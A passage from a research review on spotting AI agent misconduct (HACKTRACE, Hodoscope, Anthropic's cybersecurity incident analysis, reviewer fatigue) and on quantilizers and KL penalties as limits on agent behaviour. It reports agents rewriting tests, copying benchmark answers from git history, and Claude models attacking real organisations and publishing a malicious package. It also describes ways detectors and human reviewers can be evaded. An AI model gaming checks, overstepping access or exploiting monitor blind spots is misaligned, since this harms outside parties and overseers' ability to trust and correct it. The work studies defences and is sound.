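Pan and colleagues warn that a detector used in training must withstand optimisation against it, because the policy may learn to evade the detector instead of behaving well.

A more recent experiment shows that this need not happen. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a coding agent that could pass its tests by rewriting them. They used labelled examples of cheating to train a detector that reads the agent's internal states as the agent writes. When they used the detector to penalise the agent strongly during training, the share of passing solutions that involved cheating fell from 82–91% to 1–5%. The agent could still produce honest, correct solutions, and the detector remained accurate as the agent changed. The result covers one 8-billion-parameter model on programming problems. A detector based on human-likeness might be easier to evade,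 because an agent could learn to cheat in ways that look ordinary.

Detectors trained on labelled examples also depend on which examples they are given. In a setting where the agent could edit its tests, Jiang and colleagues found that detectors trained only on successful cheating ranked attempts at cheating badly, with an AUROC between 13% and 65%. Detectors trained on all attempts reached at least 96%. A human-likeness estimate needs no such labels. If people rarely delete a failing test, the estimate would give the deletion a low probability whether or not the cheating worked.

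## Agent logs: finding misconduct through unusual actions

The simulations in Polynomaly came with a true reward, but the log of a working agent does not. Somebody has to read the log, which may contain thousands of actions, and judge whether the agent behaved acceptably. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) presents a tool that suggests where to start reading. The tool is meant to help find kinds of misconduct that nobody had thought to look for, which language models acting as judges can miss. Saxena recalls that such judges were surprisingly easy to persuade, and often accepted a sophisticated justification from an agent that had cheated.

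One example comes from SWE-bench, a benchmark in which agents fix real software bugs. Some of the test projects still contained their later history, including the official fix. An agent ran `git log`, which lists a project's recorded changes, to find the fix and copy it. Zhong and colleagues showed this command to Claude Opus 4.6, which called it "a routine investigation step". It recognised the cheating only after they described the trick. Its first answer is understandable, because programmers run `git log` all the time. Only the purpose was wrong, so a human-likeness estimate would probably have been high too.

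### How Hodoscope compares groups

Hodoscope needs at least two groups of runs, such as several models on one benchmark or one model on two sets of tasks. It works in four steps.

1. A language model summarises each action in two short lines, one for what the agent did and one for why. It leaves out the names of files and projects, so that the same action in two projects gets nearly the same summary. A command that prints lines 360 to 380 of a particular file becomes "Read a range of lines from a source file", followed by a likely reason.
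2. Another model converts each summary into an embedding of 3,072 numbers. A standard method called t-SNE then places the actions on a flat map, with similar actions close together.
3. For each group g, the tool estimates the density f of its actions at every point p on the map and subtracts the average density of the other groups: Δ(p) = f_g(p) − average of the other groups' f(p). Areas where the group is overrepresented appear in red.
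4. A reviewer clicks on points in the red areas and reads the original actions. The tool can also suggest an order of review. It favours actions with a high Δ that are far from those already on the list, so that the reviewer does not keep seeing the same pattern.

This method finds differences between groups, not actions that are rare everywhere. It also favours differences in common behaviour, because it subtracts densities instead of dividing them. If one group takes an action 15% of the time and the others 10%, the difference is 0.05. If the rates are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, the difference is only 0.0009, even though one group takes the action ten times as often. An agent that occasionally switched off an audit log would therefore hardly show up on the map. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that misconduct in only a few runs may not form a visible cluster.

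### What it found in 63,000 actions

The most important finding was in Commit0, a benchmark in which agents rewrite code that has been removed from software libraries. When Zhong and colleagues compared MiniMax-M2.5 with 14 other models, they noticed a cluster of git commands. The benchmark's creators had left the original code in the projects' git history, and the model was copying it. About 17% of its 940 actions exploited this history. After the maintainers fixed the flaw, which was previously unknown, the model's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8% and its running time rose from 376 to 1,404 seconds.

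Four other models lost about 12.5 percentage points each. Every published score is close to a multiple of one sixteenth, so the benchmark probably had 16 tasks. In that case, these four models solved only two fewer tasks each, and some of the drop may be due to chance. MiniMax-M2.5 solved five fewer, and its longer running time is further evidence that it had been copying.

The other two investigations rediscovered known problems. ImpossibleBench contains coding tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating. Comparing GPT-5's actions there with its actions on the original, solvable tasks revealed several kinds of cheating, including edits to the tests and code written for one special case. On SWE-bench, the `git log` trick appeared as a cluster of 79 among the 4,006 actions of the model iQuest-Coder. In each of the three investigations, the researchers spent less than ten minutes and had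 to read at most 12 actions.

To measure how much reading this saves, Zhong and colleagues wrote strict rules for identifying clear misconduct and counted how many actions a reviewer would read before reaching the first case. The table shows averages over ten repetitions.

| Order of review | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hodoscope | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Without the comparison between groups | 1 | 62 | 4 |
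| Without summaries | 3 | 8 | 31 |
| Worst fit with the other groups' clusters first | 4 | 20 | 87 |
| Random | 6 | 91 | 29 |

Hodoscope reached the first case of misconduct 6 to 23 times sooner than random reading. Comparing groups was important on ImpossibleBench, although the average of 62 without the comparison is very uncertain (standard deviation 72). It made little difference on the other two benchmarks. Without the comparison, the suggested order starts with the model's own most common kinds of action. For MiniMax-M2.5, cheating was one of these, so the reviewer could find misconduct by looking at the model's typical actions.

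The method in the fourth row is the closest to a human-likeness flag. It groups the other models' actions into clusters and ranks the target model's actions by how badly they fit, regardless of how often the target model takes them. It beat random reading on two benchmarks but took three times as long on SWE-bench, even though the researchers had tuned it using the correct answers. They explain that it cannot distinguish an odd action that the model takes once from one that it repeats. A flag on single improbable actions has the same weakness. Developers could reduce it by grouping flagged actions by kind and starting with the kinds that the agent repeats most.

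Even with Hodoscope, most of the suggested actions did not match the rules for misconduct. Of the first 20 suggestions, an average of 5.6 matched on Commit0, 1.2 on ImpossibleBench and 1.3 on SWE-bench. These figures somewhat understate the tool's performance, because the rules covered only the clearest cases and the tool is designed to move on to new patterns. But a red area on the map does not show that a difference is statistically significant, and some differences will be due to chance. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) reports that many methods that use language models to discover behaviours produce a high share of false discoveries, and proposes a method that keeps this share below a chosen limit.

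Reviewers can share what they learn with automated judges, but the results are mixed. Zhong and colleagues added six examples of cheating from ImpossibleBench to the judges' instructions. The weakest judge's AUROC rose from 62% to 68%, while the strongest judge's fell from 97% to 93%. With false alarms limited to 5%, the strongest judge's detection rate dropped from 86% to 58%, perhaps because the examples made it focus less on other kinds of cheating.

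### What a human baseline would change

Hodoscope compared models with other models, or one model's behaviour on different tasks, but never compared models with people. In principle, people could be one of the groups, which would help reveal misconduct that all models share and that a comparison between models tends to hide. If all 15 models on Commit0 had copied the old code equally often, no model would have stood out from the rest, but they might all have stood out from a group of honest programmers.

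The people would have to be doing the same tasks, though. The cluster that exposed the cheating would have stood out much less against a general record of programmers' commands, which contains many innocent uses of `git log`. *Taxi* (2026), a study of agents that check whether reported security problems are real, measured how much the task matters. On a similarity scale where unrelated runs scored 0.23, two models working on the same problem scored 0.58, while one model working on two problems scored 0.29. Comparing agents on one kind of task with people on another would therefore mainly reveal differences between the tasks.

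Even on identical tasks, many differences between models and people would be harmless. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) draws on 345,667 recorded runs and finds that models have stable styles of their own, even after controlling for the task and the software that connects the model to its tools. If models differ this consistently from one another, they probably differ from people in at least as many ways. A reviewer would have to sort through these differences to find any misconduct.

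Comparing agents takes less compute when they score existing runs. *Agent Behavior Maps* (Fujikawa, Tamura et al., 2026) calculates the probability each agent assigns to the actions in a shared set of recorded runs and places agents with similar scores close together. For eight models, these distances ranked pairs in much the same order as directly measured KL divergence. With recordings of people, the method could show which agents assign high probability to human actions. But it doesn't score actions that are absent from the recordings, so it could miss an agent's willingness to do something that people never do.

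### Odd runs and faulty runs

*Taxi* provides more direct evidence on whether unusual runs are bad ones. For each agent, the researchers modelled how one type of action usually follows another and picked out the least probable runs. In these runs, the agent looked in unusual places, such as test files and templates, because the evidence was there. Most ended with the agent correctly dismissing the report, since the code was not in production use.

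Mistakes, however, often followed ordinary investigations. Pairs of models that reached opposite verdicts on the same problem behaved almost as similarly as pairs that agreed, with a difference of only 0.022 on the similarity scale. In one case, Claude and DeepSeek read the same three files in the same order, but one concluded that a database setting was a vulnerability and the other that the report was a false alarm. At least one was wrong, but no measure of how unusual their actions were could have shown which.

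In *Trajectory Guard*, Advani (2026) tested simple outlier detection on agents' plans. GPT-5 had inserted one to three wrong steps into correct plans, such as closing the music app partway through a search for songs. Three detectors converted each step into an embedding, averaged the embeddings over the plan, and looked for unusual averages. Their F1 scores were 0.69, 0.55 and 0.53. Since 836 of the 1,836 plans were faulty, flagging every plan would have scored about 0.63, better than two of the detectors.

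Advani blames the averaging, which dilutes a single bad step, so a detector that scored each step separately might do better. Advani's own model reads the steps in order. It is trained to reconstruct normal sequences, so that abnormal ones produce large errors, and to learn which plans belong to which tasks. On validation data, it scored 0.75 with only the first kind of training, 0.82 with only the second and 0.92 with both. Unusual sequences were therefore useful warnings, though less useful than mismatches with the task.

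These results may not carry over to real misconduct. The model caught 86% and 92% of the failures in two outside collections, but neither contained any correct runs, so its false alarm rate there is unknown. It also did worse on plans with more than ten steps, and runs in Anthropic's security tests could exceed 1,800 actions.

*TrajAD* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) created subtler faults by changing one step of a correct run and having a language model continue from there. Some of these runs failed, some reached the goal by a pointless detour, and some continued when the agent should have stopped. Language models without special training scored an F1 of at most 70% and identified the faulty step in less than 10% of cases. A small model trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples scored an F1 of 82% and identified the step in 54% of cases.

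In one run, an agent repeated a cleaning action it had already completed, and an untrained model missed the fault. Cleaning is a normal action, so a monitor can identify the repeat as unnecessary only if it has a record of the first cleaning. Liu and colleagues did not test a human-likeness estimate or any other outlier detector, and the faults they studied were errors and wasted effort rather than misconduct.

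### The same action with and without permission

Sometimes a single fact decides whether an action is acceptable. Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026), in *The Agent Knew*, built pairs of tasks that differ only in such a fact, for example a line of company policy or the status of a ticket. The agent is allowed to grant someone access to a system in only one version of each pair. The two versions are identical until the agent reads this fact, and before that point monitors predicted violations no better than guessing. A human-likeness estimate that leaves out the fact will likewise give the action the same probability in both versions.

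*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published by Anthropic in September 2026, analyses four incidents in which Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which a player breaks into a practice computer to find a hidden piece of text. This happened because the models were wrongly told that they had no internet access, when a configuration error had given it to them.

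The techniques were basic. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), they included exploiting weak passwords and services that required no login. Human players do the same in such exercises, so an estimate of human-likeness based on the official description of the situation would have been high. An honest security tester who came across a stranger's live system would be very unlikely to do the same. But a monitor could have used this lower estimate only if it knew that the system was real, and neither Anthropic nor the partner that built the exercises knew about the configuration error at the time.

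Anthropic tested the effect of context by replaying part of a run in which Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company whose name resembled that of the fictional target. The model acted against the company in about 69% of the unmodified replays. The rate was almost the same, 67%, when Anthropic added a registration record showing a long-established business. When the company's system displayed a notice prohibiting access, the rate fell to 23%, and most of the remaining actions only read information. An explicit message from the operator reduced the rate to zero. Opus 4.7 had already recognised that the company was real, but it either didn't know that it had no permission or wasn't cautious enough to check.

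In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. In September it revised this view, concluding that the models had also been reckless and had explained away evidence. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic later showed separate copies of the model the outputs that the original had received during the run, one at a time and without context. The copies judged that 79% of the outputs came from real systems, whereas during the run only about 1% of the model's actions were followed by reasoning that clearly stated this.

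A human-likeness flag might have helped in this case. To open an account, Mythos 5 tried many email providers, took hundreds of actions to look for a phone number, and searched for cryptocurrency to pay for one. Anthropic thinks a human participant who had to go to such lengths would probably have realized that this was no longer an exercise. A good model of human players should therefore have given these steps a low probability, though Anthropic did not test one. If it scored only the actions, the agent's excuses would not affect its estimate. One type of monitor that Anthropic tried on the incident also read Mythos 5's reasoning, and concluded from it that the environment was simulated and nobody was being harmed.

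To look for further incidents, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan selected 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as public network addresses. Claude reviewed these, which were too many for any team of people to read, and found the same four incidents, which comprised seven runs, but no others as severe. Only about one in 1.3 million of the selected transcripts belonged to a serious incident, a much lower rate than the 100 harmful actions in a million in the earlier example.

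### How many flags a person can check

Sending more actions to a human reviewer can make a system less safe if the reviewer gets tired. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) explores this with 125 actions by coding agents, many deliberately ambiguous or disguised. Turan labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as forbidden. Simple rules scored the clear cases for risk, and a language model scored the rest. Any action that scored above a threshold went to the reviewer. On this difficult set, catching every dangerous action meant also sending the reviewer nearly every safe one.

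One person assigned all the labels. To estimate how much reviewers might disagree, Turan had a language model label the actions in three reviewer roles. Agreement was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement. The "pragmatic" reviewer labeled 87 actions safe, and the "cautious" one only 45. Human reviewers might agree more or less than this.

The tiring reviewer is also simulated. Turan assumes that the chance of catching a dangerous action after ℓ reviews is

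r(ℓ) = max[0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)],

where C is the number of reviews a person can do before fatigue sets in. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 makes no mistakes up to that point, catches half of the dangerous actions after 50 reviews, and catches only one in five from 65 reviews on.

| Capacity (reviews) | Best share of actions to review | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Dangerous actions missed when reviewing everything |
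|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The risk scores in this calculation are real outputs of a guard, but Turan points out that the benefit of reviewing less follows from the assumed fatigue curve. That curve starts with a perfect reviewer. Anthropic's professional testers did become less careful over a session, but they missed most dangerous commands even at the start, so real reviewers would probably miss far more than the table shows.

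An attacker can also exploit the reviewer's fatigue. In another of Turan's simulations, an attacker hides one malicious action behind harmless ones. If the guard sends 88% of routine actions to a reviewer with a capacity of 25, the malicious action gets through 40% of the time after 50 harmless ones. If the guard sends only 26%, the attack fails until there are about 100 harmless actions. A human-likeness flag could be especially easy to exploit this way because strange but harmless actions are easy to produce. Developers could protect the reviewer by setting a daily limit and sending only the least probable actions, but then an agent could keep a harmful action off the list by surrounding it with harmless actions that are even less probable.

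## Theory: limits on how far a system may depart from human behaviour

A flag fails if the reviewer misses the bad action. Developers can instead limit the policy itself, so that actions people hardly ever take stay rare even when nobody is checking. A quantilizer caps how much more likely the system can be than a human to take any single action, while a KL penalty lowers the system's score according to its average departure from human behaviour. For now, this section assumes that the developer knows the human distribution h exactly, although a learned model of people would add errors.

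### Sampling from the best tenth

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed quantilizers in a 2016 workshop paper. MIRI's *New paper* illustrates the problem they address with the example of a system that has to make money on the stock market and doesn't take into account whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer ranks the possible actions by estimated reward, keeps the top fraction q of what people would do, and picks from it at random. The fraction is a share of probability, so an action that people take 5% of the time can make up half of the top tenth.

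Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, gives an exact definition. Start with the highest-ranked action and add up the human probabilities until the total reaches q. Call the action that completes the total the threshold action. The quantilizer's policy is then

π(a) = h(a)/q for every action ranked above the threshold action,

π(a) = 0 for every action ranked below it,

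and the threshold action gets the remaining probability. With q = 1 the quantilizer imitates people exactly. As q approaches zero, it always takes the highest-ranked action that people ever take.

A quantilizer makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it is for people. Actions ranked above the threshold action get exactly 1/q times their human probability, and actions ranked below it get zero. For the threshold action a, let h(a) be its human probability and T the total human probability of the actions ranked above it. Those actions take up T/q of the quantilizer's probability, which leaves (q − T)/q for a. Since T + h(a) is at least q, q − T is at most h(a), so a gets at most h(a)/q.

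A limit on harm follows directly. Let C(a) be the hidden cost of an action, meaning harm that the reward does not measure, and suppose it is never negative. Then

expected hidden cost = Σ π(a) C(a) ≤ Σ [h(a)/q] C(a) = (1/q) × the human average.

With q = 0.1, the expected hidden harm is at most ten times what people cause. This bound holds even if the developer does not know which actions are harmful.

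Suppose the agent with the full disk earns the most reward for switching off the audit log, less for deleting temporary files, and the least for asking the server's owner. Suppose also that switching off the log loses the company 1,000 hours of work on average, and that the other two actions cause no hidden losses.

| q | Switch off the log | Delete temporary files | Ask the owner | Expected hidden cost |
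|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 0.01% | 80% | 19.99% | 0.1 hours |
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 99.9% | 0% | 1 hour |
| 0.01 | 1% | 99% | 0% | 10 hours |
| 0.0001 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1,000 hours |

The harm reaches the bound in every row because the only harmful action also has the highest reward. Taylor proved that no other policy has a better guarantee than the quantilizer. If a policy makes some action ten times as likely as people do, all of the hidden harm might lie in that action. Among the policies that stay within the cap, the quantilizer has the highest reward because it moves as much probability as it can to the highest-ranked actions.

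Developers can get nearly the same effect as a quantilizer by drawing N actions from an imitation model and taking the best one, as a commenter on *explained simply quantilizers* suggests. The system can choose action a only if it is among the N draws, which has probability at most N × h(a). This is the same cap as for a quantilizer with q = 1/N.

### When the guarantee fails

The proof works only if hidden costs are never negative. Carey asks what happens if the things the designer cares about but the reward leaves out can bring benefits as well as costs. Let k be the average hidden loss when people act. The table shows which policy has the best guarantee under each assumption.

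| Hidden effects of an action | Policy with the best guarantee | Guaranteed performance |
|---|---|---|
| Never a benefit, possibly a huge loss | Quantilizer | Its own average reward − k/q |
| Possibly a huge benefit, at worst a loss of c | Maximiser or imitator | Highest reward − c, or people's average reward − k |
| Possibly huge in either direction | Imitator | People's average reward − k |

In the second case, Carey shows that the worst result of any compromise is no better than a weighted average of the other two guarantees, so a compromise cannot beat the better one. In the third case, any policy that differs from h can do arbitrarily badly. To see why, suppose in the disk agent example that asking the owner saves 5 hours on average, because owners often know about a larger problem. People ask in a fifth of cases, which gains them about 1 hour per decision, and they lose 0.1 hours by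 occasionally switching off the log, so their hidden effects are a net benefit. The quantilizer with q = 0.1 never asks, so it loses 1 hour and gains nothing.

In *when to use quantilization*, Carey points out that an agent that maximises the sum of reward and human-likeness has no useful guarantee, because it still settles on one action. If people take that action one time in 1,000, the agent makes it 1,000 times as likely.

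Carey considers the third case the right model for a fully general, autonomous system, because its actions could have enormous effects of either kind. For narrower tasks, a quantilizer is a good choice if doing somewhat better than people is enough, the reward and the demonstrations together contain everything important, and the system does not give up some rare but enormous benefit of human behaviour. The reward must also rise steeply enough among the top actions to justify the extra risk. Carey leaves open whether important real tasks meet these conditions.

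### Three simulated tasks

Carey also tested quantilizers on three tasks with flawed rewards. For each task, Carey ranked recordings of human play by the flawed reward, kept the top fraction q, with values from 0.5 down to 0.01, and trained a network to imitate those recordings.

| Task | Flawed reward | What the maximiser did | Quantilizers compared with imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car: drive out of a valley | Distance to the right at each moment | Stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing | Somewhat worse |
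| Hopper: make a simulated robot move forward | Average forward lean | Leaned forward and fell over | Much better at q = 0.01, otherwise about the same |
| Video Pinball: score without trapping the ball | Game score | Trapped the ball between two bumpers | Somewhat worse |

Quantilizers beat the maximiser on all three tasks, but plain imitation did too, so this is weak evidence for quantilizers in particular. The only clear success is Hopper, where people whose robot leaned further forward also tended to do better by the true measure, so the top recordings were better examples to learn from.

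Video Pinball was the only task that met the conditions of Taylor's guarantee, since trapping the ball could only count against a player. However, the guarantee covers an exact quantilizer, and Carey's networks only approximated one from a limited set of recordings. At q = 0.01, the top 1% of the 380 recorded pinball games was about four games, probably too few to learn from. The same fraction of Hopper's 3,835 recordings was 38.

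### The KL penalty as Bayesian inference

Developers of language models commonly use the KL penalty instead, so that the system maximises average reward − β × D(π ‖ h).

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain why reward alone is not enough. The policy with the highest average reward produces only the best-scoring text, again and again. This would be true even if the reward measured quality perfectly. With the penalty, the best policy is

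π*(a) = h(a) × exp(r(a)/β) / Z,

where r(a) is the reward and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof. Writing out the divergence and combining the logarithms turns the objective into

β Σ π(a) ln [h(a) exp(r(a)/β) / π(a)] = β ln Z − β × D(π ‖ π*).

The first term on the right is the same for every policy. The second is a penalty that is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the best policy.

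The formula is much older than language models, and physicists call it the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), language-model researchers largely rediscovered results from control theory.

Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula for π* as Bayes' rule, where the reference policy is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence, and π* is the posterior. Suppose the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive, and β is 1. If people write text A 90% of the time and text B 10% of the time, and A has a 10% chance of being inoffensive and B a 90% chance, then multiplying the prior by the evidence gives 0.09 for both. The trained model should therefore write each text half of the time, which is how often each would occur among the inoffensive texts people write. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian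 Lens* (2026) applies the same interpretation to training on answers that a program can check, where only the source of the reward is different.

The safety weakness of this arrangement is that strong but mistaken evidence can overcome any prior above zero. Suppose the disk agent's reward is 10 for switching off the log and 0 for anything else. The agent switches off the log 1.5% of the time with β = 2 and 69% of the time with β = 1. The penalty has no built-in cap like the quantilizer's 1/q, so the result depends on how wrong the reward is.

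### An event with a probability of one in a million

A KL budget is a fixed ceiling on the total KL divergence over an episode. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) notes that developers often adjust β during training to keep the divergence near a target, which makes a budget a realistic model of the penalty. Suppose the budget is 10 nats and some disastrous event has probability p = 1 in a million when people act.

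To make the event as likely as possible within the budget, a policy should raise its probability to some value x and shrink the probabilities of everything else in proportion. Any other change would use up divergence without making the event more likely. The divergence is then

D = x ln(x/p) + (1 − x) ln[(1 − x)/(1 − p)].

At x = 0.763, the first term is 10.33 and the second is −0.34, for a total of 9.99 nats, so the budget allows the event about 76% of the time.

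A quantilizer with q = e^-10, or about 0.000045, has a cap 1/q of 22,026, so the event can happen at most 22,026 times in a million, or 2.2% of the time. The quantilizer also stays within 10 nats, because its divergence is the average of ln[π(a)/h(a)] over its own actions, and that log ratio is at most ln(1/q) = 10 for every action.

| Limit on divergence | Matching q | Most the KL budget allows | Most the quantilizer allows |
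|---|---|---|---|
| 1 nat | 0.37 | 9.5% | 0.0003% |
| 2.3 nats | 0.1 | 20% | 0.001% |
| 5 nats | 0.0067 | 41% | 0.015% |
| 10 nats | 0.000045 | 76% | 2.2% |
| 13.8 nats | 0.000001 | 100% | 100% |

The difference is largest for tight limits. A policy can use its whole KL budget on one event and behave like people the rest of the time. KL also depends on the logarithm of the probability ratio, so extreme ratios use little extra budget. The policy that reaches 76% makes the event 763,000 times as likely, which uses 13.5 nats each time the event happens, not much more than the 10 nats for a ratio of 22,026.

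These are the highest probabilities each limit allows, and a trained system will approach them only if the event earns enough reward. Under the KL penalty's exact solution, the event reaches 76% if its reward is about 15β higher than the reward for everything else. A simple way to make a KL penalty safer is to limit the range of the reward. If all rewards lie within a range of 10β, no action can become more than e^10 times as likely, which is the same cap as the quantilizer's.

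Without such a restriction, the penalty can fail badly. Kwa and colleagues study heavy-tailed rewards, whose extreme values become rare more slowly than exponentially. Suppose a faulty reward model gives 1,000,000 points to a text that people write once in a billion times. A policy that writes it once in 100,000 times raises its average reward by 10 points with a divergence of less than 0.0001 nats. In general, if the errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, some policy gets an arbitrarily high reward with almost no divergence while being no more useful than the reference policy.

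Very small values of q have a similar problem. Kwa and colleagues show that if errors in the score are independent of true quality and have much heavier tails, raising the score threshold for choosing outputs eventually gives outputs of only average true quality. The quantilizer's cap on harm still holds, but selecting by score no longer improves quality.

The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested seemed to have light tails. The best-scoring text they found for one of them was so improbable that writing it 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. They prove that the KL penalty leads to useful policies when errors are light-tailed and independent, though they doubt that real errors are independent.

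The chi-squared divergence, Σ π(a)²/h(a) − 1, is a measure between the two limits. It squares the probabilities instead of taking logarithms, so it penalizes extreme ratios more. Laidlaw and colleagues recommend it for this reason, and *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) develops training methods based on it. For a quantilizer with q = e^-10, it is at most 1/q − 1, or about 22,025. A policy with that much chi-squared divergence could cause the one-in-a-million event about 15% of the time.

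### Where a safe distribution would come from

In *Embedded Agency*, a survey of open problems in the theory of agents, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) find quantilizers appealing because they do not require trust in any individual action. They compare the actions to a large heap of apples with one rotten apple. If there are 1,000 apples and the rotten one looks the best, someone who always takes the best-looking apple gets the rotten one, while someone who picks at random from the best-looking tenth gets it 1% of the time.

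Demski and Garrabrant also ask where a trusted distribution would come from. People sometimes cause harm, and the guarantee allows a quantilizer to cause up to 1/q times as much on average. If people in the system's position caused a disaster once in a million episodes, a quantilizer with q = 0.001 could cause one once in a thousand.

Developers could respond by using only records of careful people, or by filtering out dangerous actions first. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) studies what happens when a system applies an imperfect safety filter and then picks the response with the highest reward. Unsafe responses that pass the filter can outrank all the safe ones, and this becomes more likely as the number of candidates grows. Limiting how far the system departs from the original distribution contains this effect but cannot remove the unsafe responses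 that the filter let through.

A clever system can't fill the top tenth with thousands of trivial variations on one dangerous plan, because the candidates come from the human distribution and the system only ranks them. Splitting a plan into 1,000 variants also splits its human probability into 1,000 parts, so the total stays the same. A parent commenting on *explained simply quantilizers* compares the use of trivial variations to children who earn points for trying new foods and argue that a small change makes an old food new.

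This answer does not work if the reference distribution gives every option the same probability. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) describes an agent with many actions, of which one leads to a good state and all the others lead to a state with a falsely high reward. An agent that randomizes its actions nearly always ends up in the bad state. A quantilizer that chooses between the two states ends up there half the time.

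### Harm from many acceptable actions

Even when each action stays within a limit, a sequence of actions can depart much further from human behaviour. Suppose the purchasing agent can choose among ten equally good suppliers, and its reward slightly favours the one with a hidden tie to its developer. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 that decides each order separately will choose that supplier every time. The probability that people would do this ten times in a row is one in ten billion, so the quantilizer makes the sequence ten billion times as likely, although each order stays within the limit. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

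Ranking whole sequences of actions and applying the cap once fixes this. The ten orders to the same supplier could then happen at most once in a billion episodes. However, the agent has to divide a single factor of ten among all its decisions. Over 100 orders, the factor averages only 1.023 per order, which leaves little room to improve on people.

Even a cap on whole episodes does not cover harm that arises across episodes or copies of the system. One trader who sells a stock on a bad day behaves normally, but 10,000 copies of a trading agent that all sell at once could cause the crash in MIRI's example. A developer could treat all the copies as one system with one cap, but each copy would then have to stay closer to human behaviour.

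### Choosing q

Demski and Garrabrant describe q as a parameter that seems to improve performance as the developer lowers it, until the system fails, possibly without warning. In the disk example, the agent almost always does something harmless at q = 0.01 but always takes the harmful action at q = 0.0001.

If the developer knows how much hidden harm people cause, there is a best setting. Suppose the rewards of human actions are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and people's average hidden cost is k on the same scale. The top fraction q has an average reward of 1 − q/2, so the guaranteed performance is

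1 − q/2 − k/q,

which is highest when q = √(2k). For k = 0.005, this gives q = 0.1 and a guarantee of 0.90, compared with 0.495 for imitation. But if the true k is 0.05, ten times as high as the developer believed, the same quantilizer guarantees only 0.45, and imitation guarantees just as much.

Everitt and colleagues derive a similar rule for an agent that can stay in any state, when the observed reward is false in a known share of states. If that share is 0.1% and the observed rewards are spread widely enough, the agent should choose at random among all states with an observed reward of at least 0.97 out of 1. It then loses at most about 0.06 per step compared with the best possible policy, whereas an agent that simply maximises observed reward can lose almost all the available reward.

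Both rules depend on the rate of disasters in human work, which is hard to measure when disasters are rare. If 10,000 recorded episodes of human work contain no disaster, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000 at 95% confidence. With q = 0.01, the guarantee would then allow a disaster in 3% of episodes.

Demski and Garrabrant add that a quantilizer has no particular reason to build agents that are also quantilizers. MIRI answers that people would rarely hand their decisions to a maximiser, so a quantilizer would rarely do so either. That answer was stronger in 2016, because programmers now delegate work to AI agents every day and an accurate model of programmers' behaviour would give delegation a high probability.

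## Theory and experiment: when the model of humans is itself a guess

No developer knows the human distribution h exactly, so a quantilizer or a KL penalty has to use a model of people, m, trained on a limited record of their behaviour. *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do*, by Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, shows that replacing h with m can remove much of the protection, even if m predicts people very well.

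Training an imitation model lowers its average surprisal on human actions, which makes D(h ‖ m) small. The KL penalty keeps D(π ‖ m) small, where π is the agent's policy. But safety depends on D(π ‖ h), the agent's distance from real people, which can be infinite even when the other two are close to zero.

The paper proves this with a coin example. Suppose people always choose tails, while the model and the agent each choose heads 0.5% of the time. D(h ‖ m) is −ln 0.995, or about 0.005 nats, and D(π ‖ m) is zero because the two policies are identical. But D(π ‖ h) is infinite, because the agent sometimes chooses heads and people never do.

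The agent with the full disk could exploit the same kind of gap. Suppose administrators never switch off the audit log, but the model gives this a probability of 1 in 10,000. The error adds only 0.0001 nats to the model's average surprisal, so no ordinary test would reveal it. An agent that switches off the log in one decision out of ten is then only 0.6 nats away from the model. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 could switch it off once in 1,000 decisions, because its limit is ten times the model's probability rather than ten times the true probability, which is zero.

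### How an agent can switch cheaply

The paper's main theorem concerns an idealised model of people called the Bayesian imitator, which starts with every computer program that could predict what people do. Each program has a starting weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so short programs count for more. After every human action, the imitator multiplies each program's weight by the probability the program gave that action. Its prediction is the weighted average of all the programs' predictions. This method, Solomonoff induction, is impossible to carry out exactly, but theorists use it as a standard for careful and open-minded prediction.

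Let U be the utility function that the agent maximises, such as its total reward, and let E be an event that has never happened before. The paper's example of an event is that the agent's next action will probably send an email to the White House. K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes x. Theorem 1 says that when E happens for the first time, then for any value v below the highest one achievable, some policy π achieves more than v and satisfies

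D(π ‖ m) < ln 2 × [K(U) + K(E) + K(v × m(history)) + d].

Here m(history) is the probability the imitator gave to everything that has happened so far, and d is a small constant for some standard code. (The published statement divides by ln 2 instead of multiplying, which is also true but looser. The proof supports the version above.) An agent in a new situation can start earning nearly the maximum reward while its total KL divergence stays below a limit. That limit depends on how simple the reward and the event are, not on how safely people behaved or how long the agent continues.

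The proof has five steps. Call the sum in square brackets Δ.

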